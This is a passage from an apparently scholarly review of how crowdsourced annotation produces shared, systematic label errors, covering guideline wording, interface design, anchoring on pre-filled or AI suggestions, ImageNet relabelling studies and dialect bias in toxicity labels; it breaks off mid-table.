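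These comparisons changed the whole task, but Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, varied only the definition raters were given, and assigned it at random. Their 354 raters each read six news articles and rated them from 1 to 6 for four kinds of bias. For linguistic bias, the average rating was 3.77 among raters whose definition concerned loaded words, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides who is responsible, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels for people. Longer versions of the same definitions raised the average by only about a quarter of a point. For the other three kinds of bias, average ratings differed by at most 0.34 points between definitions, and longer versions had no clear effect. Wessel and colleagues deliberately chose very different definitions, so ordinary rewording would probably have a smaller effect.

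Raters who shared a definition of linguistic bias still disagreed a great deal, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.17. Adding raters would average out those individual differences, but not the 0.8-point gap between definitions.

### Prescribing a standard or asking for opinions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that requesters should decide in advance whether they want raters to give their own views (descriptive instructions) or to apply one standard consistently (prescriptive instructions). To show the difference, they had three groups of 20 raters label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful.

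| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Three earlier raters had split two to one on every tweet, so ordinary posts would probably produce higher agreement. Raters given the short definition were no more consistent than those asked for their opinions, and disagreements within each group fell on much the same posts. Apparently, raters with a short definition fall back on their own standards. If they come from similar backgrounds, those standards may be similar too, and then a vague guideline lets in a shared bias that the requester never wrote down. Instructions can also reduce such a bias, for instance by telling raters which dialect a tweet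 is written in, but Röttger and colleagues caution that such prompts do not eliminate it.

The detailed guidelines made raters consistent, but the experiment had no gold labels, so it could not show that the guidelines also made them accurate. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under prescriptive guidelines as a sign that raters have misapplied the rules or that the rules are inadequate. But when all raters apply an inadequate rule in the same way, they do not disagree, so this sign is absent.

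### Whether compliance can be an error

The interview questions in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) define an annotation error as a label that does not match the stated guidelines, and treat ambiguity from incomplete instructions as a separate problem. By this definition, raters who follow a guideline make no errors. The definition is useful to a manager who has to decide whether to retrain the raters or rewrite the instructions.

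The reply is correct for the media-bias experiment, because its raters were answering different questions. An article full of loaded words may contain no demeaning labels. The reply does not apply to the students who marked unmentioned aspects as neutral, because they broke the instructions, even if they did so in the same way.

The dress code is harder to classify. Balagopalan and colleagues say that their participants were not obviously making errors of judgement. Yet a requester who used the answers about features to enforce the rule would find more violations than people do when they judge the rule directly. Models trained on those answers also predicted more violations, and lost about as much accuracy as if 20 to 40% of their training labels had been noise. This calculation treats the direct judgements as correct. But the rule depended only on the features, so one could argue that the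 raters who judged it directly were too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is right. Whether the labels are wrong therefore depends on how the requester intends to use them, which a rater may not know.

A requester who checks only whether raters followed the guidelines will not find errors that the guidelines caused. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) suggests that when more than 20% of labels are wrong, defective guidelines are a more likely cause than careless raters. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a high error rate doesn't prove that the guidelines are at fault. The Galaxy Zoo majority was wrong even more often than that, largely because of how the galaxies looked. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a more direct check, in which projects record the guideline behind each label, which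 they usually fail to do. A requester who discovers a faulty rule can then find the items that depended on it and have them relabeled. Items that match no rule would also show where the guidelines have gaps.

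## Screen layout, question order and pre-filled answers

Raters who understand the instructions can still make the same mistakes because of how the questions are presented. The requester decides how many questions to put on each screen, what raters see before they answer, and whether to pre-fill an answer for them to review. Survey researchers have long known that such choices affect answers, because people tend to settle for the first acceptable answer and some give false answers to shorten the questionnaire.

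### One screen or two

In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues asked 917 US raters whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All the raters read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each rater to one of five screen designs. Every design covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three raters per tweet.

| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
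|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters who saw both labels on one screen applied each label least often. They may have ticked one label and moved on when both applied, or seeing the labels side by side may have made them focus on the difference. Kern and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. In three of the four comparisons, raters also applied a label less often when the question about it came second. The largest gap was for offensive language, a label raters applied 59.0% of the time when they checked for it on the first pass through their batch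 and 54.4% on the second. Fatigue could explain that gap, since raters on the second pass were rereading up to 50 tweets.

A 2022 experiment by several of the same researchers also found large effects, but some were in the opposite direction. Raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it followed the one about offensive language. With both labels on one screen, they marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive, compared with 34 to 35% on separate screens. In the later experiment, the single screen produced the fewest offensive labels. A requester can therefore expect the layout to affect the labels but can't predict in which direction.

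Kern and colleagues compared the majority label for each tweet across designs to see whether the design changed merged labels. Chance-corrected agreement was between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement would also arise between two groups using the same screen, because a majority of three labels is unstable, and the researchers did not run any design twice. However, the single screen's labels for offensive language agreed less with those from the other designs (0.65 on average) than the other designs' labels agreed with one another (0.72). Earlier raters had split on almost two thirds of these tweets, so a more ordinary collection would probably show smaller differences.

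The experiment had no gold labels, so it cannot show which design produced the most accurate labels. Kern and colleagues recommend using several designs within a project, so that the effect of any one design appears as a difference between groups of raters.

### What a rater has just seen

Earlier items can also change how raters judge the next one. One rater who scored texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they rated the next texts as less subjective than they otherwise might have. The paper lists similar findings for emotional intensity, product reviews and, in a 2024 study by Beck and others, hate speech and offensive language.

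The Estonian project showed the texts to each rater in a different random order. Suppose that the preceding items shift a score by an amount that averages zero and has variance τ². If all n raters see the items in the same order and react alike, their shared shift adds τ² to the expected squared error of their average score, however large n is. If each rater gets an independent random order, the shifts add only τ²/n. With five raters, randomising therefore removes four fifths of this part of the error. It also lowers agreement, and the paper suggests that the different orders may partly explain why its raters' scores differed. If all raters drift late in a session, for example by growing stricter, randomising spreads the drift evenly over the items but does not remove it. The project had no group with a fixed order, so it could not measure the benefit of randomising.

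A common influence can shift raters' judgments even when it makes them agree less. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 raters given a prompt meant to elicit their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 among 44 raters in a control group. Their labels for each item also varied more than the control group's.

*Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) measured how misleading context affects raters' agreement with gold labels. Raters on Mechanical Turk judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and the gold labels were earlier judgments by professional assessors at NIST, the US standards institute. On a plain screen that showed the topic, title and text, the raters matched the assessors about 80% of the time.

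To test for anchoring, the pull of a first value or suggestion on a later judgement, Eickhoff had some raters guess a document's relevance from its age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index". These raters then saw the title and text and could revise their answer. Their final answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a comparison group that saw everything at once. If some raters kept their guess and the rest judged as well as the comparison group, about 44% must have kept it. When raters saw the title and text first and the useless information second, accuracy rose to the comparison group's level.

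Anchoring on one's own first guess can create a shared error when raters' guesses lean the same way, as they did here. Half the documents were relevant, but 58% of first guesses and 57% of final answers were "not relevant". Among raters who saw everything at once, 46% of answers were "not relevant".

Eickhoff tested three other designs, in which the screen itself gives everyone the same push:

- When the age, length and k-Index fields read "unknown", raters judged 44% of documents relevant, compared with 59% when the fields were complete.
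- When raters could see how earlier raters had voted, accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, apparently because they followed early mistakes.
- When raters ranked three documents, they put a certain irrelevant document first 12% of the time. This rose to 35% when a similar but worse document replaced one of its competitors.

In a larger run on 4,500 topic-document pairs, Eickhoff also examined how the labels affected comparisons of search systems. Research groups enter their systems in the yearly TREC evaluations, which rank them using NIST's labels. Eickhoff reranked the systems using the crowd's labels and calculated how well the two rankings matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

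| Design | Labels matching NIST's | Correlation with NIST's ranking, eight evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain screen | 79% | 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Similar but worse alternative | 71% | 0.66 to 0.86 |
| Fields marked "unknown" | 70% | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| Earlier votes visible | 69% | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Guess before reading | 63% | 0.53 to 0.72 |
| Vote across the four biased designs | 69% | 0.61 to 0.84 |

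The lowest correlation, 0.53, came from an evaluation of medical searches in which the correlation for the plain screen was 0.79. Someone using such labels to choose a search system could easily pick the wrong one. The guess-first labels also gave worse results in training. On news articles, a search system trained on them scored 0.21 on a standard measure of ranking quality, below the 0.25 of a word-matching formula that needs no training. The same system scored 0.32 with labels from the plain screen and 0.38 with NIST's.

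In the last row of the table, a vote among the four biased designs was right 69% of the time, less often than the best of the four alone. It would have been right about 76% of the time if the designs had produced independent errors. Difficult documents probably explain some of the shared errors, and Eickhoff chose these designs because they were likely to mislead. Mixing designs can reveal that a screen affects the answers, but this result gives little reason to expect a vote across designs to correct the errors.

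Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, turned findings of this kind into 12 questions for requesters to ask before collecting labels. These include whether the task reveals other people's evaluations and whether raters might fix on a particular reference point. The researchers applied the checklist to a labelling task of their own and to crowdsourcing papers from three years of a leading conference. They concluded that such biases could affect the vast majority of the studies, whose authors rarely considered them. The checklist would have flagged most of Eickhoff's designs. The only support for it comes from the researchers' own applications, which did not measure whether it improves labels.

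### Answers to correct

Projects often save money by having a program label the items first and asking raters to correct its labels. Berzak, Huang and colleagues tested this on grammar in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). In 360 sentences written by learners of English, five trained students marked each word's part of speech, the word it depended on and the type of relation. For every sentence, one student worked from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the answers.

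One parser got both the dependency and its type right for 82.3% of words, and the other for 82.1%, when scored against the version that a student had begun from scratch. The scores rose to 89.2% and 87.9% when each parser was scored against the students' corrected version of its own output. About a third of the apparent errors were no longer counted because the students had left them uncorrected. Each parser also scored more than two percentage points higher against the corrected version of the other's output than against the version begun from scratch, which suggests that students accepted analyses that the two parsers shared.

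The fifth student, who did not know how each version had been made, preferred the from-scratch version in 57 to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of label. This rose to 74 to 85% where a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one parser had produced, but was only 52 to 58% where both parsers had produced it. Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that raters review the answers on which several parsers agree and do the rest from scratch. They did not test this procedure, and both parsers had learned from the same training data, so their agreement could also reflect a shared mistake. The from-scratch version was also subject to anchoring, because its reviewer started from a completed answer and kept about 95% of it.

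Pre-filled answers make raters agree more. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Marcus and others, in which raters gave the same part of speech for 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch and for 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Marcus and others also found the corrected labels more accurate, so some of the extra agreement probably came from more raters choosing the right label, but raters can also agree because they overlook the same wrong suggestion.

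Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, raise the same objection to studies that use agreement to show that pre-filled labels are good. They also cite Fort and Sagot, who found that errors are more systematic in pre-filled labels than in labels made from scratch. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, 2,784 raters checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. On screen, the researchers attributed each figure to an AI, but they had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. After three opening tables, raters judged seven more, and four of the suggested figures for those seven were wrong.

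Raters handled 66 to 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 57% for someone who rejected every suggestion. Raters caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. If five raters each independently have a 31% chance of catching such an error, a majority catches it 18% of the time. For one table, 79% of raters rejected a correct figure because they needed to know an accounting rule to recognise it as correct. All the raters saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes they would have made without them.

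In the experiment, half of the raters had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These raters rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of raters had no clear effect on how carefully raters checked, and neither did showing three wrong suggestions at the start. Raters' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 raters who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it. Raters who had not taken the survey performed like those who liked AI, so an ordinary crowd may share their trust in it.

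Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how labels change when raters aren't shown a proposed class. They had raters relabel objects in four well-known image collections. Each rater saw a box around an object and a proposed class, such as "cup", which they could confirm or replace with another. (ImageNet's raters had to answer yes or no to a similar question.) The proposals came from people at an earlier stage of the project, not from an AI. For samples of 1,000 objects, they also collected 11 labels per object without showing a proposal.

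| Objects | Change in votes for the proposed class when raters saw the proposal | Remaining difference after statistical correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen items (COCO) | +16.8 points | +7.2 points |
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | +7.0 points | +3.2 points |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | +6.1 points | +5.5 points |
| Animals (COCO) | +4.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Street scenes (KITTI) | −1.8 points | −1.5 points |

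The proposed answer made the largest difference for kitchen items, perhaps because a cup can look like a bowl, and it had no such effect in one of the street collections. Part of the difference may come from question order. The version without proposals shuffled objects of all classes, so raters could not get used to repeating the same answer.

Hiding the proposal removes its influence, but raters then took about twice as long. The cheaper remedy is to estimate the influence and subtract it. Suppose that a share δ of raters accept any proposal, and that a share B of the others would choose the proposed class on its merits. The observed acceptance rate is then A = δ + (1 − δ)B, which gives

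B = (A − δ) / (1 − δ).

If δ is 0.2 and 60% of raters accept the proposal, the corrected share is 50%. Penquitt and colleagues simplified a published method of nearly this form. As the table shows, the correction removed more than half of the difference for kitchen items and Pascal VOC, but less than a tenth for Cityscapes.

### Raters who ask a language model

Raters may also bring in a suggestion that the requester never offered, such as a chatbot's answer. If two raters each paste an item into a chatbot, their answers are no longer independent. If each of five raters has a one-in-three chance of using the same model, and it gives all of them the same answer, at least three will use it on 21% of items. On those items, the model's answer becomes the majority answer whatever the other raters choose. If the chance is 80%, this happens on 94% of items. Using different models would not restore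 full independence, since the nine models that Kohli tested often made the same mistakes.

Most available estimates of language model use by crowd workers come from tasks in which people write text. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for 33 to 46% of their summaries of medical abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about a third among 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for researchers.

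By the summer of 2025, language model use had diverged between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and recorded their keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They inferred that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had no confirmed cases to check these inferences against. Their definition of use also includes people who only had a model tidy their grammar, which would not make their opinions more alike.

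*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of these, 44 reported seeing answers that a model had produced, and 14 of the 44 had noticed very similar answers from several workers. A common source would produce this similarity, but requesters can see it only in written answers. When raters just click "relevant" or "offensive", those who copy a model's answer look the same as those who agree independently. No comparable estimate exists for such tasks.

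Xu and Malkin also tested two ways to prevent participants from using language models. They asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI and found no use among them, but use was already so rare on that platform that the request may have made little difference. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. Ordinary attention checks help little because language models pass them easily. No participant appeared to use an AI agent that operates the browser by itself, as such agents were not yet widely available. When Xu and Malkin later tried several of these agents on surveys, the agents often identified themselves as AI when asked and declined to answer surveys meant for people. The researchers therefore recommend asking directly about AI use in the survey, as well as recording keystrokes.

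## How the ImageNet labelling question produced systematic errors

A search engine proposed a class for each photograph in ImageNet, and raters could only accept or reject it. Most research uses a subset of 1,000 classes that the project's creators chose for a yearly competition. This subset has about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so researchers usually measure a model's accuracy on the validation images. Several teams have relabelled those images, which makes it possible to trace many of the errors to the question raters were originally asked.

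### A class name, a search and a grid of images

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure, which follows the one that Deng and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, devised for the full collection. The classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. For each class, the creators sent the synonyms to several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from the parent class, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese and Spanish. Each image arrived already labelled with the class whose name had retrieved it.

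Raters on Mechanical Turk then saw the name of one class, its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of images. They marked every image that contained an object of that class, whatever else was in the picture. An image entered the dataset if a "convincing majority" marked it. The required majority varied by class. At least ten raters first voted on a sample of the class's images, and their votes determined how much agreement the rest needed. Raters did not know the other 999 classes and could not suggest a different label.

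*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) calls the ImageNet labelling question somewhat leading. The 1,000 classes include 24 breeds of terrier, but a rater who sees only one breed's name has no reason to look for the details that distinguish it from the other 23. Search engines also tend to make the mistakes that raters are least able to catch, because a wrong result usually shows an object that looks like the right one or has a similar name.

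Suppose that 70% of the search results for a class show the right object, 20% show something similar and 10% show something unrelated. Each rater accepts 90% of the right images, 70% of the similar ones and none of the unrelated ones. If one rater checks each image, 18.2% of the accepted images are wrong. With a majority vote of five independent raters, 19.4% are wrong. As the number of raters grows, the error rate approaches 22.2%, which is the share of similar images in the search results after the unrelated ones are removed. Extra raters make the dataset slightly worse here because they add proportionally more similar images than right ones.

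*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes the class "tiger cat", which contains striped house cats, small wild cats from the Americas and tigers, although tigers have their own class. An image classifier identified nearly a quarter of the class's training images as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues trust this as an estimate of the true share. The mistake looks too obvious for raters to miss, and they take it as a warning about raters' expertise and motivation, but a rater could also accept a tiger by literally applying WordNet's definition of a tiger cat, "a cat having a striped coat". Few people would choose "tiger cat" for the same photograph if "tiger" were shown next to it.

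ImageNet's creators, Russakovsky and colleagues, inspected 1,500 test images and found five labelling errors, or 0.3%. They had split the new images randomly between the test and validation sets, so the two sets should have similar error rates, but later teams judged more than a tenth of the validation labels wrong. Like the raters, the checkers were probably judging whether a given label seemed to fit, which would have led them to make the same mistakes.

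### The same images with the options side by side

Tsipras and colleagues tested how much the labels depended on the form of the question. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and collected about 14 possible labels per image by adding the top five predictions of ten image classifiers to the official label. In the first task, they repeated ImageNet's procedure for each of these labels. Nine raters judged each grid of 48 images and marked the images that contained the single class named at the top.

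For nearly 40% of the images, raters chose some other label at least as often as the official one. For more than 70%, they chose another label at least half as often as the official one. This is partly because some photographs contain several objects, such as a monitor on a desk. But raters often accepted many labels, sometimes ten, for an image in which they saw only one object.

The 40% includes ties, pictures with several objects and classes that mean the same thing, so it is not an error rate. The official label was also at a slight disadvantage, because the images had entered ImageNet when raters voted for that label, and some of those votes were due to chance and would not recur in a second vote. Tsipras and colleagues reran the analysis with five raters per image instead of nine, which should have magnified this effect, but their conclusions did not change.

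In the second task, new raters saw one image together with its most plausible labels. They marked one label for each distinct object and then said which object was the main one. The researchers used this task for the 6,761 images on which the first task had left a strong alternative to the official label. Raters chose far fewer labels than in the first task. Both tasks used untrained members of the crowd, and a person who cannot tell two terriers apart in one task cannot do so in the other. The difference in the number of labels must therefore come from the question rather than a lack of expertise.

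Part of the drop occurs because raters could choose only one label per object. Tsipras and colleagues counted the labels that at least two raters had chosen for the main object. If nine raters each picked one of five labels at random, only 2.8 labels on average would get two or more votes. Raters who choose between alternatives can therefore look more certain than they are, and may still choose wrongly. However, the side-by-side question does prevent the same crowd from approving several incompatible labels for one object.

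Raters confused some pairs of classes so badly that they accepted both labels for images of either class. Classifiers still learned to separate some of these pairs. The raters had not supplied the distinction, so it must have come from the search results. For other pairs, no classifier did much better than chance, probably because the search results mixed the classes too. The task sometimes made the distinction harder, as when the Wikipedia links for "laptop" and "notebook" overlapped.

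Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, extended the side-by-side approach to the whole validation set. Six classifiers proposed labels, and where all six agreed with the official label, the researchers kept it without showing the image to raters. Five raters saw each of the remaining 24,889 images with up to eight labels at a time and answered yes, no or maybe to each label. The researchers merged the answers with the Dawid-Skene model.

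The official label was among the accepted labels for 90% of the images that had at least one. Another 3,163 images had no accepted label, and counting their official labels as wrong too brings the error rate for the full set to 15.7%. Many corrections required no special knowledge. For example, raters who could see the alternatives identified a "quill" as a feather boa and a "passenger car" as a school bus.

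The procedure could miss errors in two ways. The six classifiers had been trained on ImageNet's training labels, so all of them could repeat an official mistake, and the image would then never reach a rater. For images officially labelled as animals, Beyer and colleagues counted the official label as a sixth rater, because the crowd knew too little about species and the search results had sometimes come from expert websites. Where the search had gone wrong, this gave the wrong label an extra vote.

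Their data also show that the official labels follow a pattern. Most photographs in the class "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, which have classes of their own. Choosing one of the correct labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two strong classifiers matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which of several correct labels the search query had probably supplied, so part of their measured accuracy came from predicting how the dataset was made.

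### Wildlife images and what experts saw in them

Neither study provided much evidence on animals that ordinary people confuse. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, recruited 20 specialists with at least graduate-level training to check the labels on the 13,450 validation images in the 269 wild-animal classes. The specialists judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. The share ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half the images were mislabelled. Classes that name a single species had an error rate of 15.5%, compared with 9.2% for broader ones such as "scorpion".

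| Class | Images wrong | What the wrong images mostly show | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 96 to 98% | Domestic ferrets | The other species is far more common |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species | A "kit" is also a young fox |
| Goldfinch (*Carduelis carduelis*) | 90% | American goldfinches | Two species share a common name |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars | Few people know the difference |
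| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves | The name invites a literal reading |
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets | The birds look alike |

Only one or two of the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret" show the right species (Luccioni and Rolnick give both figures). They did not have the original votes, so they infer the cause from the photographs, which were mostly taken inside people's homes. The black-footed ferret is an endangered nocturnal animal that few people photograph, so a search for its name would return mainly pet ferrets. Raters then saw a grid full of ferrets and a request to mark the black-footed ones. Few would have known that pet ferrets belong to a different species, and the screen offered no other label. Almost all the images would have looked alike, so nothing showed that the pets were the wrong animal.

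Seventy-one percent of the birds that the experts found in the wrong class were species that live in the United States. Luccioni and Rolnick attribute this kind of bias to image search, which returns more pictures from some regions than from others.

Luccioni and Rolnick asked experts much the same yes-or-no question about one proposed label that the original raters had answered. Their study therefore changed mainly the raters' knowledge, whereas Tsipras and colleagues had changed only the question. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had also reviewed the list of classes in their field and so knew the alternatives. It still indicates that experts can reject many wrong proposals without a better interface. The true error rate may be somewhat higher than 12.3%, because Luccioni and Rolnick resolved ties between experts in favour of the official label.

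A side-by-side choice would have helped with the cranes, because the great egret has its own class. But many of the wrong images show species that are in none of the 1,000 classes, so any class a rater chose would have been wrong.

### Selection frequency and the attempt to repeat ImageNet

An image's selection frequency for a class is the share of raters who mark it as containing that class. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used selection frequencies to build a new test set, ImageNet-V2, that was meant to be as difficult as the original. They collected new candidate images with the original procedure and had about ten raters judge each one, along with a sample of the old validation images. For each class, they then chose ten new images with the same spread of frequencies as the old ones. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures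 had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones did too.

The average selection frequencies were almost equal, at 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones, yet classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. Selection frequency did matter for accuracy, because classifiers did about two points better than on the original set when tested on another new set made up of the images with the highest frequencies.

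Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the gap to the matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often raters in general would accept a label. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone tosses every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time and seem to match the trick coins, but on further tosses they will land heads only about half the time.

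The candidates for the new test set were like the fair coins, since they came straight from a search and many had low true frequencies. The old images had already passed ImageNet's filter. A candidate that scored 80% was therefore more likely to have been lucky than an old image with the same score. Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Let the true frequencies of the old images follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution and those of the candidates a Beta(α, β) distribution, which gives more weight to low values. If n raters judge each image, matching on their votes produces a set whose true frequencies are distributed as

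n/(n + α + β) × Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Beta(α, β).

With α = β = 2, the old images have an average frequency of 0.6 and the candidates 0.5. With ten raters, the old distribution has a weight of 10/14, so the matched set averages only 0.571. Forty raters would raise it to 0.591.

To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new raters judge each image. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognise after all. (Both figures are higher than before, perhaps because the researchers accepted only raters with a good record.) Correcting for the difference shrank the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. The first study's data also support the explanation, since the gap grew from 12 points to 14 when the researchers used five of its raters per image instead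 of ten.

This bias begins as random noise, which the selection step turns into a difference that always has the same sign. Using more raters reduces the bias but does not correct mistakes like the ferrets, which would have carried over into the new test set even with a perfect match.

### False labels and incomplete ones

The most thorough relabelling is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) present in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained raters went through all 50,000 validation images and drew a box around every immediately noticeable object from the 1,000 classes. They labelled related classes in the same batch so that easily confused labels came up together. Before labelling a class, they looked through its images and wrote a definition. By the paper's count, about 12% of the official labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have several valid labels, and 3.8%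 contain no object from any of the classes.

These figures overlap, and together they mix two quite different faults. The paper's counts make it possible to separate them:

| What the new labels show | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, which is the official one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid labels, including the official one | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid label, which is not the official one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
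| Several valid labels, none of them the official one | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows are false labels and add up to 12.1%. The 30.6% in the second row are incomplete. An image labelled "desk" may also show a monitor, but the raters were asked whether it contained a desk, and they answered correctly. Users of the dataset later caused the problem by treating one true statement about a picture as its only correct description. Anyone who adds the two groups and reports that over 40% of ImageNet is mislabelled is blaming the raters for that decision. Still, an incomplete label can be a poor description. The raters of Tsipras and colleagues saw several objects in 2,156 images, and in 650 of these, most raters picked something other than the official label as the main object.

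False labels affect models differently from incomplete ones. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, names a valid label for 97% of the images in the first row and 36% of those in the third. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, falls only from 81% to 46%. Volkov and colleagues conclude that the images in the third row are hard, which fits the drop in both models. EVA-02 may also have fallen further because it learned ImageNet's mistakes from the training images, which went through the same labelling procedure.

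The 12% figure depends on what the class names mean. When a name did not fit the images, Volkov and colleagues preferred to change the name and keep the images. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but Kisel and colleagues point out that the class contains ordinary sunglasses. They also found that the validation images for "canoe" are all kayaks. If a team redefines such a class to match its pictures, the original mistake is no longer counted, even though it affected every image. The share of false labels would probably be higher if it were measured against the original definitions.

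ReImageNet's raters could also share errors. All seven have a European background, and none is an expert on wildlife. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect how the raters interpret some concepts, such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. The raters also work from one table of definitions, so a mistake in a class's definition affects the labels of every image that contains that class. They see suggestions from AI models too, which the researchers acknowledge may influence them. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, the raters adopted its answer, or added it to their own, about half the time. Some of those changes may have been deference to the model rather than corrections.

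Other relabellings provide a partial check. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ReImageNet with the labels from Beyer and colleagues and found that the two sets agree on whether the official label is right for 86% of the images. Most of this agreement is on official labels that both sets accept. Leaving out images on which the raters were unsure, Guo puts the error rate at 11.1% using ReImageNet and 15.7% using the labels from Beyer and colleagues. If the two sets disagree on 14% of the images, they can both reject only about (11.1 + 15.7 − 14)/2 = 6.4%, so each team found many errors that the other did not. Kisel and colleagues had found similar disagreement among earlier corrections, with only 33% of the validation images given identical labels in all the studies that reviewed them. They attribute this to differences in how the teams interpreted the classes.

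Guo also looked at the images for which none of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet predicted the official label. By ReImageNet's standard, 61% of these labels are false, so unanimous disagreement with a label is a useful warning sign. But these images account for only about a fifth of all false labels. For the rest, at least one classifier predicted the wrong class that the search engine had supplied and the raters had approved.

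## Toxicity labels: dialect, beliefs and stereotypes

Nobody can settle whether a post is toxic the way a zoologist can identify a black-footed ferret in a photograph, because that depends on what the requester means by "toxic", who wrote the post and who reads it. Researchers have still found consistent skews in toxicity labels, mostly by comparing groups of raters or changing what raters know about the author. They disagree about how many of these labels are mistakes.

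### African American English and the label "offensive"

African American English is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Several of its ordinary expressions contain words that outsiders regard as swearing. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", and speakers of the dialect do not hear it as an insult. Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that was trained on crowd labels to score comments for toxicity, gave the first sentence 95% and the second 6%.

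Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, reported those scores and looked for the same pattern in two collections of labelled tweets. They did not know who had written the tweets, so they used a model to estimate, from the wording, the probability that each tweet was in African American English. The model had been trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, together with census data on race. They then correlated these probabilities with the labels.

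| Collection | Label | Tweets | Correlation with African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at least three raters per tweet | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
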